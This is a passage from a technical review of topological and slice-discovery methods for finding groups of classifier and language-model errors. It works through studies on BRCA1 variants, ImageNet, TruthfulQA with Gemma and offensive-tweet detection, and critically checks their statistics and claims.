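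The paper doesn't report how the researchers split the records into training and test halves. If the split was random, about half of the test records with a twin would have had that twin in the training half, probably as a near neighbour. Spreading would then pass the right answer from one copy of a mutation to the other, which could account for part, perhaps most, of the eight-point gain. The duplicates are easy to remove. The National Library of Medicine's *API for ClinVar Variants*, a search service built on the same file, drops the records for the newer genome version and merges those that share a variant number.

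Different mutations at neighbouring positions also get similar coordinates, because Enformer takes long stretches of DNA as input and most variants change only one or two letters. This is less of a flaw, because a laboratory that finds a new BRCA1 variant would know the labels of many variants close to it. But holding out a whole region of the gene would show how well the estimate works where few labels are available.

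### Does the topology improve the estimate?

Liu and colleagues don't report spreading labels on the plain neighbour graph. Their baseline for error detection is the classifier's uncertainty, which doesn't directly use the training labels around an input. The gap between 0.66 and 0.90 therefore combines the benefit of using nearby labels with whatever the topology adds. Including a vote among the nearest training variants as a baseline, similar to the distance-based detectors in a later section, would have separated these two effects.

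In theory, removing edges could help or hurt. GTDA tends to cut edges between inputs with very different predictions. If such an edge connects two unrelated inputs, cutting it stops a misleading label from spreading. But when the model is confidently wrong about one input and right about its neighbours, cutting the edges between them may remove the evidence of the error. The smoothing in step 1 reduces this risk by pulling an isolated wrong prediction towards the predictions around it.

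Liu and colleagues did use the plain graph in another comparison. For each variant in an exon (a protein-coding stretch) of BRCA1, they counted how many of the coding variants within three steps came from the same exon. GTDA's graph did best, ahead of the plain graph, Mapper and two common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. So the edges GTDA removed disproportionately linked distant parts of the gene. This is encouraging, though any rule that cut the longer edges might have had a similar effect, and the count doesn't directly measure errors.

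They also acknowledge that other methods can produce similar error estimates or even correct the labels. They argue that GTDA is useful because an analyst can look at the map and see why a prediction is suspect, which training inputs lie nearby and how those inputs are labeled. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns explanation more than accuracy.

In a small part of the BRCA1 protein, for example, the classifier called some mutations harmful and others harmless. Those it called harmless all replaced a single DNA letter, whereas those it called harmful inserted, deleted or duplicated letters. Across the coding region that the researchers examined, insertions, deletions and duplications made up 70% of the variants predicted harmful and 6% of those predicted harmless. A simple table of predictions by mutation type would have shown this pattern. The map is more useful for finding exceptions,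 such as one component with 34 insertions, deletions or duplications that the classifier considered harmless.

### Photographs that one model misses and another gets right

GTDA can also combine the probabilities of two models on one map. Liu and colleagues used this to compare AlexNet, an older classifier with about 60% accuracy, with ResNet, which reaches about 75%, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both models did well on pictures of screwdrivers when the handle and the tip were clearly visible. ResNet usually still classified the picture correctly when it showed only the tip, a small part of the handle or a person using the tool, but AlexNet usually failed. On a second map, they compared ResNet with the newer VOLO, which reaches about 87%. ResNet often predicted "chain" for pictures that contained both a hook and a chain.

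These failure groups are easy to describe, and a confidence score can't provide such descriptions. However, the researchers picked the groups out by eye from maps with more than 3,000 components each. They don't report whether partly hidden screwdrivers also cause AlexNet to fail on photographs outside the map.

Another group from the second map contains pictures with a desk, a monitor and a desktop computer. VOLO tends to label all of them "desktop computer", even when the official ImageNet label is another object in the picture. These predictions count as errors, but a person might well accept them.

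### Wrong labels that look like model failures

In practice, analysts count an output as a failure when it disagrees with its label. If the label is wrong, they count a correct answer as a failure and a wrong answer that matches the label as a success.

The best-known example from the GTDA paper is of the second kind. In the "gas pump" part of the Imagenette map, the researchers found seven pictures of cars that the dataset labels "cassette player". They suspect the pictures came from sales listings that mentioned the car's cassette player. Purdue University's press article about the research, *The mind’s eye of a neural network system*, presents this explanation as fact and says that the neural network repeatedly mislabelled cars. But the wrong labels were in the dataset, and the network mostly reproduced them.

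When the researchers retrained the classifier 100 times, it disagreed with the label on an average of only 1.3 of the seven pictures. An engineer who reviewed only the classifier's recorded errors would have missed most of the seven. Even the disagreements don't show that the classifier did badly, since Imagenette has no class for cars.

In all 100 maps, at least four of the seven pictures sat close together in one component, near images of a different class, and in 74 maps all seven did. None of 10,000 random groups of seven images met the same conditions. This shows that the map is stable, but it is a weak test of whether an analyst would find the problem without knowing about it, because pictures of similar cars, unlike random pictures, lie close together in activation space anyway. An analyst would also want to know how many harmless groups look just as suspicious.

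The researchers also tried influence functions, an established method for estimating how strongly each training example affects a prediction. Both GTDA and influence functions found confusing "cassette player" images, but influence functions took almost four hours and GTDA about a minute. GTDA also placed each image among related ones, which is how the researchers noticed that the cars formed a group.

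A label can also be one of two defensible answers. Liu and colleagues mapped the predictions of a network that sorts 39,747 Amazon products into ten categories, and many of the estimated errors lay on the boundary between "Routers" and "Networking Products", even though a router is a networking product. The researchers had labeled each product with the first match in its list of categories, which ran from general to specific, so the same kind of device could get either label depending on how Amazon had filed it. A second, more advanced network had trouble with the same categories. Improving the model wouldn't reliably fix these errors, because the choice between the two labels doesn't depend on what the product is.

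The BRCA1 labels have a similar weakness. A variant counts as harmful if any current ClinVar submission lists it as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, even one that cites no criteria or evidence. NCBI points out that the better-supported submissions may list the same variant as benign. A classifier that agreed with the better evidence would then be counted as wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest that such labels explain many of GTDA's mistakes. They found 2,031 variants, in 771 nodes, whose estimated error was off by more than 0.5. Of these nodes, 662 (86%, though the paper prints 81%) contained at least one variant with insignificant or conflicting evidence. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other nodes also contain such a variant. If one variant in ten had such evidence, 88% of nodes holding 20 randomly chosen variants would contain at least one.

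*KG-Neighbor* (2026), a paper on visualising high-dimensional data, treats such cases more carefully. Its method for choosing neighbours reduces mismatches between an item's neighbours and its meaning. A separate diagnosis, IDP, then sorts the remaining mismatches into placement issues, label issues, boundary cases and unresolved cases, so that users don't automatically blame the visualisation.

Chest X-rays provide the best evidence that GTDA can find wrong labels, because experts had checked some of the labels. The dataset contains 112,120 images, and its makers extracted the labels from radiologists' reports by text mining. Experienced radiologists had separately labelled 810 selected test images. On 222 of these, they disagreed with the dataset about whether the image was normal or abnormal. A model that agreed with the experts every time would score only 73% against the dataset's labels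 for these images.

Liu and colleagues flagged an image's label as suspect when the estimated error and the apparent error disagreed. This happened when the spread labels matched the classifier's prediction but the official label did not, or the other way round. Of the 265 labels they flagged, the experts had rejected 138, or 52%. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 73 rejected labels. In the component that the paper uses as its illustration, the experts had rejected 14 of the 17 flagged labels, a much higher rate than the overall one.

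The AUROC was 0.75, against 0.60 for a score based on the classifier's confidence. It measures how well the method finds wrong labels, whereas the 0.90 for BRCA1 measures how well it finds the model's failures. Duplicates are also less of a concern here, because no patient had images in both the training and test data.

The classifier's prediction cancels out of this score when there are only two labels. Suppose the spreading gives an image 0.8 for abnormal and 0.2 for normal, and its official label is normal. If the classifier predicted abnormal, the estimated error is 0.2 and the apparent error is 1. If it predicted normal, the errors are 0.8 and 0. The gap is 0.8 either way, apart from a small effect from the researchers' rescaling of the estimates. The score measures how strongly the labels of nearby training images contradict the image's own label, and a simple vote among its nearest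 neighbours might find many of the same mistakes.

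## Finding groups of wrong answers in a language model's benchmark results

In April 2025, BluelightAI published *Evaluating LLM Hallucinations with BluelightAI Cobalt*, a blog post that uses a relative of Mapper to look for failure groups in a language model's benchmark answers. BluelightAI sells Cobalt, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its *Research & Writing* page lists many posts by Gunnar Carlsson, who co-invented Mapper and co-wrote *Fibers of Failure*, an earlier work on failure groups.

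The benchmark is TruthfulQA, a collection of questions based on common myths and misconceptions. BluelightAI chose a format in which the model picks one of two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, scored 66.7%.

### Five groups of questions that mislead Gemma

Cobalt starts from an embedding, which gives each item in a dataset a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. It then builds a graph of the items. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post with graphs made in Cobalt, calls the graph-building method a variant of Mapper. According to *The Cobalt Workspace*, BluelightAI's guide to the software, Cobalt then searches for connected regions with high error rates.

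Cobalt uses error only in this last step, whereas Fibers of Failure used it as a lens while building the graph, so the questions in a Cobalt node need not have similar errors. The points in this study are questions rather than activations, because BluelightAI left Gemma's internals for a later post. The graph can therefore show which kinds of question Gemma gets wrong, but not where they lie in its activation space.

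The search returned five failure groups, with accuracies from 22% to 44%. The worst group, at 22%, consists mostly of leading questions about people who share a first name with someone more famous. One is about an American producer named Elon with a talent for comedy, and the surname options are Gold, which is correct, and Musk. Gemma did much worse on this group than random guessing would, so it seems to have been biased toward the famous name rather than merely lacking knowledge of the other one.

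The post makes a good case for looking at groups instead of a list of errors. A sample of Gemma's wrong answers includes several misattributed quotes, but the sample doesn't show whether Gemma is bad at such questions or the benchmark contains a lot of them. A failure group also includes similar questions that the model answered correctly, so it has an error rate.

Finding these groups may not have required topology. TruthfulQA already divides its questions into categories, including one for confusions between people. The post doesn't include a table of Gemma's accuracy by category, which would have been an easy comparison.

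### Reading the groups with sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, and back. Its training keeps most features at zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

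In *Using TDA and Sparse Autoencoders to Evaluate TruthfulQA*, a follow-up from July 2025, BluelightAI applied existing sparse autoencoders, with 131,072 features in total, to four of Gemma's layers. About 375 features were active per token, or 0.3% of them. Over nearly 40,000 tokens of TruthfulQA text, this added up to more than 15 million feature activations, far too many for a person to read.

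Cobalt therefore built a second graph, in which each point is a feature, and combined related features into groups. For each of the five failure groups, BluelightAI picked out the most distinctive feature groups and looked at the words that activated them.

| Failure group | BluelightAI's description in April | Patterns that the features brought out in July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-known people with the same first name | "His/her name is", two occupations joined by "and" |
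| 2 | Geography | "It's called … what?", superlatives and comparatives |
| 3 | Laws and practices in different countries | Money, comparisons with the United States |
| 4 | Pseudoscience and misattributed quotes | Dreams and fantasies |
| 5 | Fact confused with opinion | "What's a fact that [group] knows is true?" |

Many of these patterns are question templates that TruthfulQA uses repeatedly. The first group also repeats names, with five questions each about Donald and Elon, four about Hillary, and two each about Bernie, Bill and Elvis. BluelightAI warns that training Gemma on these questions might only teach it to be careful with certain wording and a few celebrities.

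Some questions in the fifth group offer "I have no comment" as an answer, meant as a way to abstain. BluelightAI points out that this works poorly in a multiple-choice test, so the format may have caused some of the recorded failures.

These are useful findings about the benchmark, though a count of repeated phrases would probably have revealed the templates too. The features also describe what distinguishes the questions in a group, which may not be what causes the errors. One could test this by rewording the questions while keeping the names and checking whether Gemma's accuracy changes.

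Feature descriptions can also be wrong. In a comment under *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the person who shared its code reports that GPT-2, an older language model, has a large group of features that respond to the previous token, and that most of their automatically generated descriptions were mistaken.

In April, BluelightAI also promised a post on using the geometry of features to find signs of hallucination before anyone checks the answer, but it doesn't appear to have published one. The July post analyses the same answers after the fact, and nothing on the company's list of posts up to February 2026 fits the description. Its *Graph Modeling for Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2025) also covers groups of failures, in an image generator, but uses synthetic data. The latest post on the list, *Mapping Concept Evolution*, traces how concepts develop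 across the layers of another model.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested a single feature as a possible warning sign. The feature reached an AUROC of 0.814 at telling whether a 27-billion-parameter model knew the person or thing in question. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither number measures how well the method detects wrong answers, which a later section covers.

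### How many bad groups chance produces

The groups' error rates may overstate how often Gemma fails on each type of question, because Cobalt selected the groups for their high error rates, and part of a high rate may be bad luck. BluelightAI considers the rates good estimates, which they would be if someone had defined the groups before seeing the errors.

Suppose Gemma's true accuracy is two thirds on every kind of question, so there are no real failure groups. If a search examines 200 random groups of 15 questions, Gemma will get seven or fewer right in 8.8% of them, or about 18 groups. Those groups will have an accuracy below 47%, and each may contain a few questions that seem to share a theme.

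| Result in one group | Accuracy | Probability by chance | Expected number in 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer right out of 15 | at most 47% | 8.8% | 18 |
| 3 or fewer right out of 15 | at most 20% | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| 22 or fewer right out of 50 | at most 44% | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| 5 or fewer right out of 23 | at most 22% | 0.001% | 0.003 |

The last row is close to BluelightAI's worst group. That group includes 20 questions about six first names, according to the July post, and must have at least 23 questions in total for its accuracy to be 22%. Gemma almost certainly does have trouble with these questions, but because they repeat a template, it's unclear how far the problem extends beyond them. An accuracy of 44% is harder to judge without knowing the group's size. It would be strong evidence of a real weakness in a group of 50, but in a group of 16 it would happen by chance one time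 in 20.

Random groups also understate the problem. A search for high-error regions can adjust a group's boundary to include one more wrong answer and leave out a right one, so it effectively selects from far more than 200 groups.

Cobalt's default settings do little to prevent this. The software accepts a group with as few as three failures, and at Gemma's error rate, 21% of random groups of five questions would contain at least three. It also searches the whole dataset unless the user restricts the search. The guide lists a significance test for groups that are more common in new data than in old, but none for failure groups.

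The remedy is to look for groups in one part of the questions, then use the rest to measure the model's accuracy on each group. The analyst must assign the remaining questions to groups by a rule, such as placing each in the group of its nearest neighbour, and must choose this rule before looking at the answers. Neither of BluelightAI's posts reports such a check, although Cobalt lets users restrict the search to a subset.

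Holding out questions leaves fewer in each group, which makes real weaknesses harder to confirm. If a group has 12 held-out questions, one could confirm it when the model gets at most four right, which would happen by chance only 1.9% of the time. A group with a true accuracy of 22% would pass this test about 90% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 44% would pass only 33% of the time, even though its weakness is real.

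Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Their procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. It compares the error rates for questions with and without each property in one half of the data, then shuffles the yes/no labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. If a property's difference is larger than chance would readily produce, the property must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, in the other half.

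They first tried this on 160 questions they had designed, each asking for a code hidden in linked tables. Some questions took three table lookups to get from a project to its code and others took one, and JANUS correctly confirmed that the longer chains caused more errors. The difference was 67 points in the first half and 48 in the second, so the first estimate may have been too large even though the effect was real.

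Haiku answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on the public benchmark MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and 56 of 115 on a subset of another, LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long texts. SliceLine, an existing tool that searches combinations of properties, found groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench. Neither JANUS nor standard statistical tests confirmed any individual property on either benchmark.

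Repantis and colleagues didn't test SliceLine's combinations on held-out questions, so some of them may be real. But one LongBench group, with an error rate of 93%, was defined partly by a low density of named entities, one of its three conditions. In a separate analysis, questions with this property had an error rate 36 points higher in the first half of the data but only 5 points higher in the second. For a single property, a difference as large as the first would occur by chance 0.8% of the time, but the researchers examined 34 properties.

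Their simulations also show that samples this small easily miss real patterns. JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. With 75 to 80 questions in each half, the difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. When a pattern fails the check, the model may still handle those questions poorly, which is a reason to collect more of them.

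### Slice discovery without topology

Outside topology, researchers call a failure group a "slice" and the search for such groups "slice discovery". According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods often relied on metadata, such as recorded categories, so they could miss weaknesses that the categories didn't capture. Later methods search an embedding instead, as Cobalt does.

Domino and Spotlight, both from 2022, became standard points of comparison. Domino places images in a space shared with text, groups images on which the model makes similar mistakes, and retrieves a description for each group. Spotlight looks for dense regions with high loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are.

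*Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) uses a neighbour graph instead. It links two inputs if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, then removes every input that the model classified correctly. Each remaining connected group of at least M inputs counts as a failure pattern. This is close to topology, since H0 also tracks connected clusters, though across all distances instead of at one setting. The definition doesn't require a minimum error rate, but mistakes scattered thinly among correct answers rarely link up, because most of their nearest neighbours are correct answers.

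They mainly want to reduce the amount of labeling needed. Their method chooses which inputs a person should label next, balancing unexplored regions against those where it has already found mistakes. On 15 image datasets, the best versions needed labels for an average of 11% of the inputs to find the first pattern, compared with 33% for random selection. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to recover several known groups of errors in toxic-comment detection, with only 2–10% of the labels that assign errors to groups.

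In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2026), Yu, Zou and colleagues directly measure how closely a group's members are connected. They link each input to its k nearest neighbours and count how many of each group member's neighbours also belong to the group. The average count is the group's compactness. If k is ten and, on average, six of a member's neighbours are in the group, the compactness is 6.

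Their method, MCSD, gives every input i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σ w_i l_i + λ Σ w_i w_j q_ij.

Here l_i is the model's loss on input i, and q_ij is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards large errors, the second rewards compactness, and λ sets the balance between them. The weights can add up to no more than a fixed share of the dataset size, and the inputs with the largest weights form the slice.

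Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on dcbench, a benchmark of 886 image-classification settings in which the weak slices are known. Each method finds slices using one set of images and is scored on another. The scores below are the percentage of a slice's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known slice.

| Method | Slices from misleading correlations | Rare slices | Slices with noisy labels |
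|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

MCSD also worked on text. A language model trained to detect toxic comments recognised 61.2% of them overall, but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD found. The comments in that slice mostly expressed positive attitudes towards minorities, which the model apparently associated with harmless comments.

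These scores don't resolve the selection problem, because every dcbench setting contains a real slice. MCSD selects a set number of inputs even if the errors are scattered at random, so an analyst who doesn't know whether a slice exists still needs held-out data.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026), a newer method, did better than Domino on four other image datasets. It works with models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then derive the answer from them. It groups the model's mistakes by the concepts involved. On these models, the share of top-ranked images from the right slice was 78–100% for CB-SLICE, 41–86% for Domino and at most 21% for k-means, a common clustering algorithm that ignores errors. This suggests that using the errors helps find failure groups. Cobalt and Fibers of Failure also use them, in different ways.

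However, CB-SLICE requires a model built around concepts, and its groups contain only mistakes, so they don't show how often the model classifies similar images correctly. In one known slice, land birds photographed over water, the model classified about 80% of the images correctly.

In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) use ordinary embedding and clustering, despite the method's name, and ignore the model's internals. They report that 9% of the test inputs, chosen with their map, exposed every fault they had planted in the models. A random selection of the same size had a 65% chance of exposing a fault.

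None of these studies compares its method with Mapper, and BluelightAI's posts on TruthfulQA don't compare Cobalt with any of these methods. The claim that topology finds failure groups better than these methods is therefore untested. A test would be straightforward because the dcbench datasets already include the activations, predictions and correct labels that Mapper needs, along with known slices to check its groups against.

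## A text classifier whose regions follow its predictions, right or wrong

A map of activation space can warn of failures only if wrong answers lie apart from right ones. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) used Mapper on a classifier that detects offensive tweets and found that right and wrong answers often lie together. Most regions of their maps were almost uniform in what the classifier predicted, but where people disagreed about the tweets, the same regions contained a mixture of true labels. The researchers were studying how a model handles ambiguity, but their measurements bear directly on whether a map can detect errors.

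### Six lenses on the last layer

The dataset, MD-Offense, contains 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US presidential election and racial justice. Five US annotators judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. The vote was therefore 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model that can be adapted to classification, on about 6,600 of these tweets. For each test tweet they then took 1,024 activations from the last layer, which are the numbers the final classification step receives. They built separate maps for the three levels of agreement, and each map used one of six lenses:

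- the tweet's position along the line from the average non-offensive to the average offensive training tweet;
- the first principal component of the training tweets;
- the distance to the farthest training tweet;
- the length of the activation vector, meaning its distance from zero;
- two random directions, as baselines.

None of these lenses uses a test tweet's true label, so the maps avoid the circularity of Fibers of Failure.

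Each lens had 40 bins with 30% overlap. The researchers chose these settings by inspecting the graphs, since Mapper is sensitive to them. Within each bin, they clustered the tweets with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and discards isolated points as noise. A group could be as small as two tweets.

Most of their measures describe connected components, which are sets of nodes linked by edges, either directly or through other nodes. A component's purity is the share of its tweets that have the component's most common label. The researchers computed purity once with the true labels and once with the predicted ones. Majority match is the share of components whose most common prediction is the same as their most common true label. Edge agreement is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same majority label. Training raised this share at every level of agreement about the tweets' labels,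 but least for the most disputed tweets.

### Uniform predictions, mixed labels

The table gives averages over the six lenses, along with the classifier's accuracy.

| Annotators' vote | Test tweets | Accuracy | Components at least 90% uniform in prediction | Components at least 90% uniform in true label | Majority match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 856 | 61.5% | 98.0% | 31.5% | 77.7% |
| 4–1 | 909 | 82.2% | 98.0% | 54.8% | 94.1% |
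| 5–0 | 1,292 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 81.8% | 97.1% |

A component that is at least 90% uniform in prediction but less than 90% uniform in true label must contain both right and wrong answers. Subtracting the two columns shows that this is true of at least two thirds of the components on the most disputed tweets. It is also true of about 18% of the components on the undisputed tweets, where all five annotators agreed and the labels are much harder to question.

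The lenses don't seem to cause the uniform predictions, because about 95% of components were uniform in prediction even with the random lenses. Discarding isolated points doesn't explain the uniformity either. HDBSCAN dropped about 26% of the most disputed tweets under the first two lenses, and these may well have been near the boundary between the classes. But it dropped only 3.8% under the distance lens, where every component was uniform in prediction.

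The uniformity isn't very surprising, since the classifier computes its prediction from the same 1,024 numbers that determine where a tweet lies. Two nearby tweets will usually get the same prediction, whatever their true labels, unless the decision boundary runs between them. If the network represents a harmless tweet much like offensive ones, the tweet lies among them and the classifier labels it offensive too.

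Long training can strengthen this effect. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes neural collapse, a state in which each class's training inputs gather tightly around their average and the classifier picks the class with the nearest average. If new inputs behaved the same way, a misclassified input would sit next to correctly classified members of the class it was mistaken for. RoBERTa-Large probably didn't reach this state, since the researchers trained it for only three rounds and found several separate regions per class.

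The pattern was weaker in the other five models. On the most disputed tweets, the share of components with uniform predictions ranged from 59% for BERT-Base to 88% for DeBERTa-Base, although the paper describes these models' prediction purity as near-perfect. In all five, far more components still had uniform predictions than uniform true labels (28–35%).

### Twenty tweets with the same prediction

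Suppose a component contains 20 tweets, and the classifier predicts that all of them are offensive, but 6 are harmless. On a map coloured by prediction, the component is one uniform region, and the 6 errors are visible only when the predictions are compared with the true labels.

Once an analyst has those labels, they can estimate that a new tweet landing in the region has roughly a 30% chance of being a false alarm, and compare that with the classifier's usual error rate. Liu and colleagues used nearby labels in a similar way to estimate errors. But unless the 6 errors also cluster in one part of the region, the estimate is the same for all 20 tweets, so a warning would also cover the 14 that the classifier got right.

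The classifier could also be wrong about most of the region.

| Wrong answers among the 20 | Purity by prediction | Purity by true label | Do the majorities match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 70% | Yes |
| 14 | 100% | 70% | No |
| 19 | 100% | 95% | No |

With 14 or 19 errors, the component is a real cluster of failures that an engineer would want to find, but on a map coloured by prediction it looks exactly like the component with 6 errors. Purity by true label doesn't identify it either, because the component with 19 errors has the highest purity of the three.

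The majority match of 77.7% on the most disputed tweets appears to cover only pure components, those whose tweets all share a true label, so it doesn't show that more than a fifth of all components are clusters of this kind. The paper's formula covers all components, but a caption in its appendix restricts the measure to pure ones, and the numbers fit the caption. With the second random lens, for example, the percentages imply 19 components, of which 5 are pure. The reported match of 60% could be 3 of 5, but no whole number out of 19 gives 60%.

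On this reading, a mismatch is a component in which at least 80% of the answers are wrong. Very small components can produce mismatches by chance. If the classifier's errors were scattered at random, it would be wrong on both tweets in about 28% of pairs that share a predicted label and also share a true label, and wrong on all three in about 20% of such groups of three. The observed rate of 22% lies between these values. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the mismatched components, so it's unclear whether any of them is a failure group that would persist on new tweets.

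### When the label is in doubt

Many of the errors on disputed tweets may count as errors only because of how a few annotators voted. In one of the paper's examples, a tweet accuses Florida's governor of trying to kill people. Three annotators called it offensive and two didn't. The classifier called it non-offensive with 96.4% confidence, which was scored as a mistake but would have been scored as correct if one of the three had voted differently.

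When five annotators split 3–2, one picked at random agrees with the majority 60% of the time. The classifier's accuracy of 61.5% is therefore about the same as a single annotator's, though the annotators have an advantage because their own votes helped decide the label. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) argue in *NUTMEG* that researchers should account for both differences in annotators' competence and systematic disagreement between them. Either could produce a mixture of labels within a region, as could the classifier's mistakes.

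Other labels are wrong, like those of the cars in Imagenette. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a tool for visualising activations, showed that 50 photographs labelled "tiger cat" in ImageNet split into two clusters in the later layers, one of which consisted of tigers.

These objections weaken the result for the disputed tweets more than for the undisputed ones, but the evidence for the undisputed tweets still comes from one task and one dataset. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a classifier separating real astronomical signals from false ones made most of its errors near the border between the two classes. An analyst could find such errors on a map without labels, though checking for low model confidence would probably find many of them too.

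### Clustering only the errors

Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025) studied only the errors on a similar task in *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*. They clustered the 196 English and 106 Arabic texts that two classifiers had got wrong, using the texts' last-layer activations. The clusters mostly followed the wrong predictions. About 97% of the English errors and 91% of the Arabic ones had the most common predicted label in their cluster.

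An engineer can't learn much from such clusters. When people saw four texts from one English cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one only 28% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The researchers then clustered the same English errors using Sentence-BERT, a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. These clusters mostly followed the group that the text was about, such as a religion or a gender, and people found the odd one 68% of the time. Sentence-BERT didn't help with the Arabic errors, where people did worse than guessing.

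This supports BluelightAI's choice to map an embedding of the questions instead of Gemma's activations, at least for describing failures. But Otey and colleagues left out the correct answers, so the study can't show whether errors are separated from correct answers in either space.

### Do wrong answers separate anywhere else in the network?

For language models, this seems to depend on why the answer is wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two models 12,293 factual statements to complete. A model may associate Barack Obama strongly with Chicago, which leads to a correct answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born. To identify such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output changed.

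In LLaMA-3-8B, wrong answers that relied on such associations largely overlapped with correct ones in activation space. A classifier trained on last-layer activations separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69. It reached 0.93 for the other wrong answers, which formed their own cluster. The overlapping errors made up 16% of this model's errors, but they were much more common for well-known subjects, which people may ask about most.

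Labels can reveal a separation that the overall shape of the activations doesn't show. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave 11 language models correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA. Linear classifiers trained on the activations distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97, including 0.93 for Gemma 2-2B, the model BluelightAI studied. A much simpler rule, which checks whether an activation is closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones, did about as well. Features computed without labels reached only 0.51–0.62.

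The useful differences lay in just two to eight dimensions. Mapper clusters by distance over all dimensions, so it could easily miss such a difference among larger ones unrelated to correctness. However, Cho and colleagues used answers supplied by the benchmark, and detecting false statements isn't the same as detecting a model's own errors. Classifiers trained on one dataset also did little better than chance on others.

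The choice of layer also matters. In the eight models with at least a billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) likewise found the most reliable signals between half and three-quarters of the way through. Rair and colleagues mapped only the last layer, so they may have missed a separation in the middle of RoBERTa-Large. They got much the same result with five two-dimensional lenses, but a new lens only changes how Mapper divides the same last-layer activations.

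*CLUE* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for longer chains of reasoning. Successful and failed attempts overlapped in the early layers and formed compact, separate clusters in the final ones. The clusters were visible in a projection that doesn't use labels, which makes this the clearest counterexample to the tweet study. Failed attempts may also differ from successful ones in other ways, such as length, which could help to separate them.

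In image models, earlier layers often contain information that could correct the last layer's errors. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier on each of a network's 12 layers and tested them on 16 datasets. Across the datasets, at least one of the 11 earlier classifiers was right on 18–76% of the images that the last one got wrong. These figures overstate what an operator could use, because the operator would have to know which classifier to trust for each image. On CIFAR-10, at least one earlier classifier was right on 67% of the last one's errors, but the best single classifier was right on only 31%.

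An operator who can label some errors could instead train a classifier to predict them directly. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) did this for four image datasets and achieved high AUROCs, although the small number of errors made training difficult. For language models, activations can add little to signals that take less compute to obtain. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector based on the model's output, and the AUROC rose by between 0.0016 and 0.0596 across two models and two tasks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the question. The late layers did reflect whether the model would refuse to answer, which the network itself computes. The paper argues that correctness is "a relation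 between output and world that the model need not represent."

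## Persistent homology of batches: unfamiliar images and tampered prompts

Mapper gives each input a place on a map, while persistent homology produces one barcode for a whole set of points. The main studies in this section therefore score batches, one using 150 images at a time and the other 4,096 prompts. Both separate ordinary batches from unusual ones almost perfectly, but neither checks whether the model's answers were right, and a batch result implies little about a single input.

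### How training simplifies the shape of a class

The image study builds on a claim by Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained small networks to separate two classes of simulated points with tangled shapes, and followed each class through the layers. They described the shapes by Betti numbers, which count features at a fixed scale: β₀ counts connected pieces, β₁ loops and β₂ cavities. In one dataset, the first class is nine separate disks (β₀ = 9, β₁ = 0). The second is a larger disk with nine holes, each containing one of the small disks (β₀ = 1, β₁ = 9).

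The experiments used only networks that classified every training point correctly and got about one new point in 10,000 wrong. In these networks, each class nearly always ended up as a single piece without holes. In a smaller example with five disks, the number of pieces fell from 5 to 4, then 2, then 1, mostly in the later layers.

ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each neuron's output, makes this easy because it replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer can shift part of a class to where all its coordinates are negative, and ReLU then collapses that part to a single point. The hyperbolic tangent, an alternative to ReLU, keeps different numbers different, except when rounding makes them equal. Networks that used it simplified the classes more slowly.

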